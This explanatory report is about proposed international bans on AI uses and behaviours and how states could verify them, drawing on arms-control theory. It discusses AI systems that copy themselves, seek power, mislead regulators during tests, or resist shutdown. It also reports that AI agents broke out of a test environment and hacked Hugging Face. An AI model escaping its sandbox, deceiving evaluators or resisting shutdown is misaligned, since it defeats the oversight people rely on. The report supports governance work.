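# Verifiability and the choice of international AI prohibitions

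## What AI prohibitions have been proposed internationally?

An AI red line is a prohibition on a use or behaviour of artificial intelligence that its proponents want to hold in all circumstances. Since 2024, scientists, campaigners and some governments have urged states to agree on such prohibitions, as they have for chemical and biological weapons. The proposals include keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions and outlawing software that copies itself without permission. No worldwide treaty contains a list of such prohibitions. Part of the difficulty is that a state that accepts a ban will want to know whether its rivals are obeying it, which would be far easier to check for some of the proposed bans than for others.

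### Basic terms

A use red line limits what people or states may do with AI. Under a ban on mass surveillance in public places, for example, a system might be able to follow a face through a crowd, but nobody could deploy it for that purpose. A behavioural red line limits what an AI system itself may do, or be able to do, whatever its user asks. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a civil society post on the OECD's AI policy website, gives the example of a system that must refuse every request for help with a biological weapon, including requests crafted to get round its safeguards.

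The same harm can fall under both headings. That post treats surveillance first as a ban on deployment and then as a requirement that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) be unable to track its owner's neighbours, even if the owner wants it to do so for security. In both cases the legal duty falls on people, so a behavioural red line in practice obliges developers to build systems that stay within it and to demonstrate this before release.

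Monitoring means collecting information about what a party does. For example, a government could keep a register of all large AI training runs, the computing jobs in which developers build a model from data. Verification means using this information, and any other evidence, to judge whether the party is keeping an agreement. An inspector might compare the register with a data centre's electricity use and conclude that the operator left out a large run.

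A technology is dual-use if it has both permitted and prohibited applications. For example, an AI system that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or an intruder exploit them, and the technical work is much the same in both cases. Many of the proposed bans therefore depend on purpose, scale or authorisation, and leave the underlying technology legal.

### From Beijing to the Global Call

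An early list came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western researchers. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which the participants agreed in Beijing in March of that year, contains five red lines, all of them behavioural. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, which also rules out creating new systems of similar or greater ability;
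- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross any of the other four lines.

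The last item, unlike the others, is meant to protect the checks on the rest, since testing an AI system reveals little if the system can behave well during tests and differently otherwise. The scientists also sketched how enforcement might work. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines, and countries would gain access to global markets only if an international audit found that their domestic rules met the common standard.

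Some of the five prohibitions are much easier to define than others. The scope of the one on power-seeking depends mostly on the meaning of "unduly". *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* uses it as its example of a hard case, because a system that acquires more computing power to finish a harmless task is also, in a sense, gaining power. Self-replication involves identifiable actions and outcomes, so a testable definition looks more achievable.

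Two months after the Beijing meeting, at the AI Seoul Summit, companies made a weaker promise. Twenty technology organisations signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a parallel statement about identifying such thresholds. The companies' thresholds are not strict red lines, because each company sets its own and may carry on after crossing it if it judges its safeguards adequate. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published internal safety policies with thresholds for dangerous capabilities before the summit, and the commitments extended a similar approach to a wider group of firms.

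The broadest proposal is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched on 22 September 2025 during the UN General Assembly. It urges governments to agree internationally on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed at launch, and the total later passed 300. They include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ahmet Üzümcü, former head of the organisation that oversees the chemical weapons ban.

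The campaign offers ten examples of what an agreement might prohibit, six on uses and four on behaviour.

| Subject | Kind | What the ban would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command and control | Use | Delegating launch authority or critical command decisions to AI |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Use | Deploying or using weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear human accountability |
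| Mass surveillance | Use | Using AI for mass surveillance or for social scoring, the rating of citizens by their conduct |
| Human impersonation | Use | Using or deploying systems that deceive people into thinking they are dealing with a human |
| Children's safety | Use | Generating child sexual abuse material; facilitating hidden or manipulative interactions with minors |
| Mass persuasion | Use | Deploying systems more persuasive than human experts to manipulate large populations simultaneously |
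| Cyber attack | Behaviour | Releasing, without control, agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | Deploying systems that facilitate the development of such weapons |
| Self-replication | Behaviour | Developing or deploying systems able to copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation |
| Termination | Behaviour | Developing systems that people cannot shut down at once after losing meaningful control of them |

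Three of the Beijing lines remain here in some form. The lines on power-seeking and deception were dropped, and the six uses are new. The entries also apply at different stages. The bans on self-replication and on systems that nobody can shut down both cover development, so a laboratory could breach them before it released anything. The entry on cyber attack covers only uncontrolled release, and the one on weapons of mass destruction covers only deployment. An outsider checking compliance would therefore have to look in different places. The harms also differ in how bad a breach would be, how likely anyone is to notice it, and how surely they could trace it to a culprit.

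The precedents that the campaign cites are also uneven. For nuclear command, it cites a 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese heads of state that humans should stay in control. For surveillance and social scoring, it cites a 2021 UNESCO recommendation, which all 193 member states adopted but which does not bind them. For self-replication, it cites the support of the IDAIS scientists, and for termination, the Universal Guidelines for AI, a civil society document from 2018. These last two endorsements do not commit any government.

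The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* does not endorse any specific red line, including its own ten examples, and leaves the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. This probably helped the campaign assemble such a wide coalition. It also means that the campaign has asked for verifiable prohibitions without showing that its examples are verifiable. The organisers would like a treaty with a clear list of prohibitions, national regulators to license and audit advanced systems, and an independent technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

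In the months after the launch, the organisers held six workshops in five countries and reported that the same six concerns came up independently at each: loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, children's safety, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This agreement is some evidence of shared concern, but people who attend a red-lines workshop are not a random sample of diplomatic opinion. Mass surveillance is not one of the six, although the campaign cites wider formal support among states for prohibiting it than for any other prohibition.

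### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The campaign had planned how to meet its deadline. States could endorse initial red lines at the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026. The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum for discussing AI rules, could then consult scientists, civil society and companies, and summarise clear and verifiable red lines in an outcome document at its July meeting in Geneva. By the end of the year, either a General Assembly resolution would welcome those lines and invite negotiations, or ministers from a group of willing states would start negotiating a binding treaty.

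The United States objected at the first stage, in India. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke there of rejecting global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The Geneva dialogue in July did not settle the matter. In October the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review of the UN's autumn meetings, still described the UN's universal processes on AI as young, and as a place where narrower efforts "might eventually meet".

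Governments did show interest in AI. According to the same review, 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's debate that September mentioned it, compared with five speeches four years earlier. On 23 September France, as president of the Security Council, convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The meeting came two months after AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of a test environment and hacked the software platform Hugging Face.

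Bengio and three company heads briefed the Council. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the request closest to a red line. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, alongside systems for evaluation and verification. Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring what AI systems can do.

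The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, took opposite positions on global governance. Kratsios told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to "constrain it with new global governance structure", as Borenstein and Peltz reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (2026). China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes Beijing as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. But the disagreement is mainly about institutions. In *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report for the state news agency Xinhua, Shang and Tan (2026) write that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, appealed for solidarity and for equal weight on development and security,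 which is compatible with almost any list of prohibitions or with none. Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide its own controls, while the French foreign minister pressed for common rules under the UN.

Washington has been more willing to deal with Beijing directly. After a summit in Washington later that week, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (President Trump prefers that term to "artificial intelligence") and a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel. Neither side has promised to refrain from anything, so the channel is more like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow than a ban. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it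 is unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what form notification would take.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account mentioned keeping AI under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The two had already discussed the need for guardrails at a summit earlier that year, which the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cited before the July dialogue in Geneva.

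Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is easily mistaken for an international agreement, but no foreign government is a party. The companies agree to maintain internal safety controls, admit outside auditors and give their boards an oversight role. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that it creates no legally binding rules, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up one of its terms as "police yourselves". On these accounts, the accord consists of procedures and contains no red line. Mahmood (2026) also discusses it in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, a column published in Pakistan's Express Tribune at the start of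 November. He adds that some American policymakers, whom he does not name, want to extend their country's lead over China by up to two years before negotiating an AI agreement with Beijing.

*UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (Euronews, 24 November 2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had urged states to draw up, within a year, a framework that would include all countries and manage the risks of AI. The deadline would fall in late 2027, and such a framework would not have to prohibit anything.

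With less than four weeks of 2026 left, states have not reached the international agreement on AI red lines that the campaign wanted by the end of the year. The main autumn meetings produced neither the resolution nor the ministerial statement that the organisers had set as their minimum. Autonomous weapons are a partial exception. Governments at a UN arms conference agreed in November to start drafting rules, but The Science Diplomat reported that they left open whether the rules will be binding. For AI in general, another opportunity comes in 2027, when Britain takes over the G20 presidency. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that he would use the presidency to seek a single set of global standards for safe development.

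## Why should the harms on one list be judged separately?

The ten examples in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* differ in how much harm a breach would cause, how likely anyone is to notice it, and how likely it is to be traced to a culprit. These factors vary independently, so a government that knows a breach would be catastrophic cannot infer whether it would find out about one.

### Severity, detectability and attribution

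Severity means how much harm a breach could do and whether anyone could undo that harm. A refund can mostly repair the damage from a chatbot that poses as a human to sell insurance, but nobody can recall an engineered pathogen once it has spread.

Detectability covers how likely outsiders are to notice a breach and whether they would notice in time to respond. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on the lessons of arms control for AI, that if states discover a forbidden training run after the developer has finished and copied the model, they learn of it too late for the discovery to serve as a warning.

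Attribution means tying a breach to a particular state, company or person with evidence that others accept. Detecting a breach does not guarantee attribution. A power grid's operator may know within minutes that an intruder has shut down a substation but never learn who did it. Daley also separates the two problems for AI training. A secret cluster of chips is hard to detect, while a training run split among several firms or countries is hard to attribute, and its parts are hard to add up.

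How well states could check an agreement depends on what it covers. Harack, Trager and colleagues rated several types of agreement in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They judged that states could not yet verify rules on the computations inside data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They rated the verifiability of limits on AI-enabled weapons "very limited" at the time and only "limited" after the same five years.

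### Definability as a precondition

Before the three tests apply, a prohibition has to be definable, meaning that the parties can word it precisely enough to agree on whether a given act breaks it. Otherwise, nobody can detect a breach.

*AI red lines*, a World Economic Forum article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of one of the Forum's advisory councils, proposes three criteria for a good red line. The first is clarity, meaning that the behaviour should be well defined and measurable. The second, obvious unacceptability, requires severe harm and a clear conflict with social norms. The third, universality, requires the rule to apply in the same way across contexts, countries and periods.

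The group then lists nine possible red lines and admits that some of them fail its own criteria. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is obviously unacceptable but difficult to define, because whether advice is effective depends on the user's intentions and existing knowledge. Defamation law has grey areas and differs between countries, as do the categories of people whom discrimination law protects. The criteria also leave a gap for treaty-makers, because a ban could be clear, obviously justified and universal even if other states had no way to notice a breach. A ban on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons is one example.

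*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* suggests a way to make vague terms more precise. Policymakers describe one boundary within which a behaviour is definitely acceptable and another beyond which it is definitely unacceptable, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them. The post's hard case is power-seeking, which it tentatively defines as an action that leaves the system with a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future. This definition is more precise than "unduly", but it would still cover harmless cases.

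The post presents self-replication as the easier case, which is probably right for copying. But the campaign's entry also covers systems that "significantly" improve themselves, and this half is much less clear. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, which records a closed-door meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025, reports the objection that self-improvement is continuous and has already begun, so any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary.

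Companies have tried to set a threshold anyway. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda from the French Center for AI Safety, quotes those that OpenAI and Anthropic were using in 2025 for AI that accelerates AI research. One of OpenAI's indicators was a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold was two years of average progress in one year. The comparison is rough because the baselines differ, but a laboratory that tripled its usual pace would have crossed Anthropic's threshold and fallen well short of the fivefold speedup in OpenAI's indicator.

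National law offers little help with such thresholds. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) collects 127 AI prohibitions from laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills outside the United States and China. None of the prohibitions defines a capability level at which it takes effect. The problem has at least drawn attention in both countries. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how governance goals could become "concrete, checkable claims".

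### Three contrasting cases

Suppose that a nuclear-armed state gives an AI system the authority to launch. One error could kill millions of people. The state would make the change in software and procedures inside one of its most secret systems, so other governments might learn of it only after a launch. Even an insider might be unsure what to report, because a person might still formally approve each step the machine proposes without any real review, a problem the London participants described as "rubber-stamping". If proof of a breach emerged, attribution would be simple, because each arsenal belongs to a known state.

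AI-generated child sexual abuse material is almost the reverse. The harm to each child is grave, but a single breach does not threaten a whole society. Evidence is plentiful because offenders share the images. The Future Society notes that reports of such material rose sharply in 2025. It also notes that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and the European Commission have opened formal investigations into companies whose products generated or spread sexualised deepfakes of children. Investigators can name a company when its product made the images. They have a harder task with a private offender who runs a model at home, and who rarely acts for a state. A treaty on this harm would mostly commit governments to policing their own residents.

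The third case is a very large training run that a developer hides from the other parties to an agreement. It is not one of the campaign's ten examples, but states might restrict such runs as a proxy limit, meaning a limit on something observable in place of a harm that is hard to observe. Daley calls a large run "a reasonably visible industrial event" because it needs chips, electricity and coordination, and it can leave evidence before the model is complete. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that outsiders could detect a facility with the computing power of about 10,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips. That figure comes from a single analysis, which by its own account did not examine active concealment closely.

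How much harm a secret training run would do is much less certain. It might produce a better translation tool or a system that can design weapons, and the amount of computation does not determine which. More efficient algorithms could also let a developer build what the limit was meant to prevent while staying under it. Secret training runs therefore have the weakest connection to harm of the cases on the list, even though they leave the clearest physical traces.

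### The ten examples compared

The table below rates the campaign's ten examples. High severity means a breach could lead to mass deaths or an irreversible loss of control. Medium means grave or lasting harm short of that, and low means harm that is mostly repairable. The attribution ratings apply once someone has noticed a breach. All the ratings are rough judgements based on the wording of each ban, and better monitoring could change several of them.

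| Example | Severity | Detectability | Attribution | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command and control | High | Low | High | The change happens inside a secret system, but each arsenal has a known owner |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | High | Low | Medium | Outsiders may see a strike without learning whether a person decided on it |
| Mass surveillance | Medium | Medium | High | Cameras are visible but the analysis is not; the operator is usually the state |
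| Human impersonation | Low | Medium | Low | Some victims discover the deception, but operators can stay anonymous |
| Children's safety | Medium | Medium | Low | Abuse images surface in quantity, hidden manipulation does not, and many offenders act privately |
| Mass persuasion | Medium | Low | Low | Effects are slow and hard to prove, and sponsors can hide |
| Cyber attack | High | Medium | Low | Victims often notice only after the damage, and attackers can disguise their origin |
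| Weapons of mass destruction | High | Medium | Medium | A public release is visible, but private use is not, and "facilitate" is hard to define |
| Self-replication | High | Low | Medium | A laboratory can cross the line in private, and escaped copies may obscure their origin |
| Termination | High | Low | High | The flaw may appear only when a shutdown fails, but few developers could have built the system |

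Six of the ten examples rate high on severity, and four of those six rate low on detectability. No example does well on all three tests. Some entries would score differently if negotiators split them up. Abuse images judged on their own would rate high on detectability, but the campaign warns that harms to children from manipulative systems are cumulative and "may not be immediately visible".

Existing rules cover the highest-stakes harms least. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues collected, one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none concerns offensive cyber capabilities, although their collection excludes military and national security law. More than half of the 127 do not specify who would detect a breach.

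The ratings do not predict what governments will endorse. Nuclear command rates low on detectability, yet Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* described the 2024 agreement on it as the only concrete understanding on AI between the United States and China. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that AI agreements may have more potential in the nuclear domain than elsewhere. Governments that fear the same disaster can apparently make a promise that neither side can check, but making the promise does not show that either side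 will keep it.

### One package or several agreements?

Judging the items separately leaves open whether states should negotiate them separately. One argument for doing so is that an all-or-nothing text loses every state that firmly rejects any part of it. If 80% of states would accept each of ten items, and their objections were unrelated, only about 11% would accept all ten (0.8^10). Objections overlap in practice, so the real figure would be higher.

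A UN vote in December 2025 shows that states can support a principle without supporting a resolution that contains it. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", which combined a widely shared principle with a much more contested goal. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States voted against and China abstained, a year after their presidents had endorsed human control. The disarmament clause may not have been the reason. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American vote to a broader hostility to global AI governance, which the delegation had expressed in response to another resolution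 on military AI.

Another argument against a package is that its least checkable item would weaken trust in the rest, but adding an uncheckable ban to a list does not make the others harder to check. In a technical version of the argument, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reasons that if a cheat needs to evade only one of several checks, it will choose the weakest, so the chance of catching it is roughly the lowest of the individual chances. With checks that succeed 90%, 80% and 20% of the time, that chance is about 20%. This reasoning applies to several checks that guard a single rule, not to a list of separate bans, because a state that wants autonomous weapons does not get them by breaking a ban on impersonation.

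A ban that cannot be verified poses a political danger to trust in the whole treaty. If one party accused another of secretly running a mass persuasion campaign and nobody could settle the matter, the accuser could cite the dispute as grounds for leaving the treaty, including provisions that inspectors were checking successfully. With separate agreements, the dispute would threaten only the one covering persuasion.

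Judging harms separately would also let states leave out bad ideas. *AI Red Lines* warns that some red lines could do more harm than good. For example, it says a ban on models at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would probably have been a mistake. It recommends focusing on severe international risks and asking, for each line, whether a Security Council resolution, a General Assembly resolution, a G7 agreement or a smaller deal would work best. The experts in London also saw summits as promising places to launch "issue-specific red lines".

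One argument for a package is that governments want different things, so negotiators have more to trade when they handle several subjects together. In many of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, AI policy is largely about getting a fair share of the benefits, such as access to computing power, and for many governments that is the more pressing concern. A state that sees little to gain from a ban on self-replicating systems might accept one in return for such access.

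A broad list also keeps more allies. In *Drawing the Line* (2026), written just before the Geneva dialogue in July, Global Partners Digital calls for prohibitions on AI that poses unacceptable risks to human rights. Such groups would have little reason to campaign for a treaty limited to catastrophes. That treaty could also lose the support of some of the governments with the most experience of AI bans. The EU has the largest body of binding AI prohibitions in the sample studied by Schwab and colleagues, who found that eight of these prohibitions, including those on scraping facial images and on real-time biometric identification, fall outside the six concerns that the campaign's workshops agreed on.

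A framework convention, a treaty that sets general commitments and leaves detailed rules to later protocols, could preserve some of these advantages without forcing states to accept every item. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that Maas and Villalobos recommend this approach. They worry that many single-issue treaties would fragment international law, but concede that a convention on AI might be too broad. They advise negotiators to name the likely protocols at the start, with timelines, and to specify how verification would work. If each protocol were optional, a government could join the convention, bargain across subjects and still refuse a ban it could not check.

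## Why would states refuse a ban they cannot check?

A government that can join bans one at a time will ask of each what happens if it complies and its rival does not. The case for letting verifiability shape the choice of prohibitions starts from that worry. It has five steps:

1. Restraint is costly if a rival cheats.
2. A state will therefore restrain itself only if it is confident of detecting cheating early enough to respond.
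3. Detection usually requires access to the rival's sites, records or staff.
4. Access also exposes secrets that have nothing to do with the ban.
5. Rivals will therefore adopt only those bans for which enough access to deter cheating is still safe to grant.

On this argument, a ban can fail even though inspectors would know exactly how to check it, because the checking would reveal too much.

### The cost of restraint

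Two states that cannot check each other's compliance face a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer mutual restraint to a race, but each does best by racing while the other holds back, and worst by holding back while the other races. If neither can see what the other is doing, both race. Harack and colleagues point out that cooperation can survive if the two sides deal with each other repeatedly and can detect cheating. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. An essay in Lawfare argues that coming second in an AI race could mean annihilation if war broke out with an opponent whose military dominance had become unassailable.

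But some restraint benefits a state whatever its rivals do. A government loses no advantage to rivals by prosecuting people who make child abuse images, and it has its own reasons not to build a system it cannot shut down. Even giving up a powerful weapon can benefit a state. Harack and colleagues quote the strategist Thomas Schelling, who observed in 1960 that a state about to acquire an unbeatable surprise-attack weapon might have reason to give it up unilaterally, for fear that a desperate enemy would strike first.

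Some writers extend the point to AI development as a whole. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American development would be worthwhile even without a deal, partly because it would slow China too. The essay *America First* notes that the case for coordinating with China assumes that China might otherwise overtake the United States. That assumption becomes weaker as the American lead grows. The first step is therefore most convincing for bans where a secret breach would give a state a large advantage over a rival, such as bans on autonomous weapons or offensive cyber capabilities.

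### How much detection is enough?

Monitoring can deter cheating without catching every breach. Suppose that cheating is worth 10 to a state, which keeps this gain whatever happens, and that its rivals will impose a penalty of 40 if they detect the breach in time. If the chance of timely detection is p, the state's expected gain from cheating is 10 − 40p. This is negative once p exceeds 25%, so a system that misses most breaches could still deter them. If cheating were worth 30, the required chance would rise to 75%.

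Rivals can deter a secret training run only if they are likely enough to detect it before the developer finishes the model. If they had a 90% chance of discovering the run eventually but only a 20% chance of discovering it in time, they would not deter it in this example.

Detection also deters only if other states have the political will to act on it, which better sensors would not provide. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If a cheating state expects its rivals to punish only half of the breaches they detect, the expected penalty in the example falls from 40 to 20, and the required chance of detection doubles to 50%.

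False alarms make a ban harder to enforce. Suppose an agreement covers 10,000 sites, 1% of which are cheating, and an alarm system flags 90% of the cheating sites and 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 90 cheating sites and 495 honest ones, so only about 15% of the 585 alarms would be real. A government would mostly punish honest sites if it acted on every alarm, but would miss the cheating if it ignored them.

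A second check would help a great deal. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, 81 cheating sites and about 25 honest ones would fail both, so about 77% of the sites still under suspicion would be cheating. But a second check often requires an on-site inspection. In this example, inspectors would have to visit 585 sites, most of which have done nothing wrong and may have secrets to protect.

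### The price of access

Many of the best technical tools for checking AI agreements do not exist yet, but Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections of data centres and similar access can often replace them. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who would work alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, question them about their work and examine the hardware by hand. It concludes that hiding an unapproved training run would then be extremely difficult for a developer. Both works are optimistic about verification, but they also show how much access a state would have to grant.

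A ban is hard to verify without some access, because showing compliance usually means proving a negative. Harack and colleagues explain that a state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but cannot easily prove that no hidden team is working on one.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) formally model the dangers of letting another state inspect one's arms. They argue that fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why states so seldom limit their arms, because an honest state could let the other side inspect unless inspection were itself dangerous.

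Their model has two states. State B could arm itself, and state A could respond with an arms build-up of its own or with war, which would be costly for both. Alternatively, A can offer B a more generous settlement of their disputes in return for B's restraint. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and, if it accepts the offer, whether to invest in arms secretly. The investment costs k and produces a new weapon with probability λ. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when B is open. B will keep to a deal if

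δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is what the two states save by avoiding a race or war, which is also the most that A can offer B as a reward. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapon than if A caught and punished it. The discount factor δ is less than 1 because future gains are worth less than present ones. The left side is the reward B risks losing, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is discovered, either because the weapon now exists or because A noticed a failed attempt. The right side is B's expected gain from arming, minus the cost. The faster B can arm and the more it would gain, the higher τ has to be. The inequality therefore sets a minimum level of monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

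There is also a maximum amount of monitoring that B will accept. A learns things from monitoring that would be useful in a war, such as where B's forces are weak. Beyond some point, A would gain more by exploiting this knowledge than by keeping the deal, so B will not open itself that far. A deal that relies on inspections is possible only if the minimum A needs is no higher than this maximum. For example, if A needs a 60% chance of detecting cheating, but any monitoring that gives it more than a 45% chance would leave B dangerously exposed, they cannot agree. A less revealing method that raised the maximum to 70% would make a deal possible.

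If monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, the model implies that a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would discover any cheating at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed. A deal was harder to reach in the earlier calculation because the cheating state kept its gain.

Coe and Vaynman tested the model against three arms races. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers were enough to reveal cheating. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces, because a country could quickly turn conscripts into soldiers and civilian aircraft factories into military ones. Inspection could have worked, as the Allies had shown by supervising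 Germany's disarmament after 1918. But Britain refused to accept inspectors itself, because they would have discovered how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

Iraq, the starkest case, had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The security office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the palaces inspectors wanted to search were his homes. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding something, and the United States went to war in 2003.

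During the Cold War, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not safely accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The 1987 treaty provided for narrower inspections. At one production site, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

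According to Coe and Vaynman, these three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the cases are important, but not that the trade-off between transparency and security caused the spending. Other scholars give more weight to domestic politics or to American leaders' belief in nuclear superiority. The missile negotiations are probably the best evidence for the theory, because they failed under one inspection plan and succeeded under another, although the Soviet leadership had also changed in the meantime.

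### Telling military from civilian uses

Some technologies make this trade-off much worse than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain the difference with two properties. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the technology looks like, how it is built, where it is deployed and how quickly it could be converted. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it tends to rise as the technology gets cheaper. When uses are hard to distinguish, inspectors need to see more, which raises the minimum level of monitoring in Coe and Vaynman's model. High integration lowers the maximum, because inspectors learn more about activities unrelated to the ban.

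Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies. Some of them changed category over time, which gave 29 cases in all.

| | Niche technology | Widely integrated technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. Few obstacles to agreement | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Agreements rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
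| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Agreements are possible, often with intrusive inspections | 5 cases: cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and satellites after 1970. Almost no agreements |

They call the last group the "dead zone". Its only agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system of verification.

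Satellites moved from the best category to the worst, which makes them an especially informative case. In the 1960s, American intelligence could identify the purpose of Soviet satellites fairly well. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armed forces and businesses had come to depend on satellites. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon. The Americans insisted they would never use it as one, but struggled to find a way to prove this. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The superpowers signed two missile treaties in the same period, so poor relations cannot fully explain the failures.

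Nuclear technology shows that states can overcome the problem of civilian and military uses being hard to tell apart. The same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, so outsiders have to inspect it from the inside. States accept these inspections partly because a visit to a nuclear plant reveals little about their tanks or aircraft.

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. They expect military systems to look like civilian ones, with any difference found only in the code, and they expect AI to spread through both the armed forces and the economy. An inspector who examined one algorithm might learn about many other weapons and products. They conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges".

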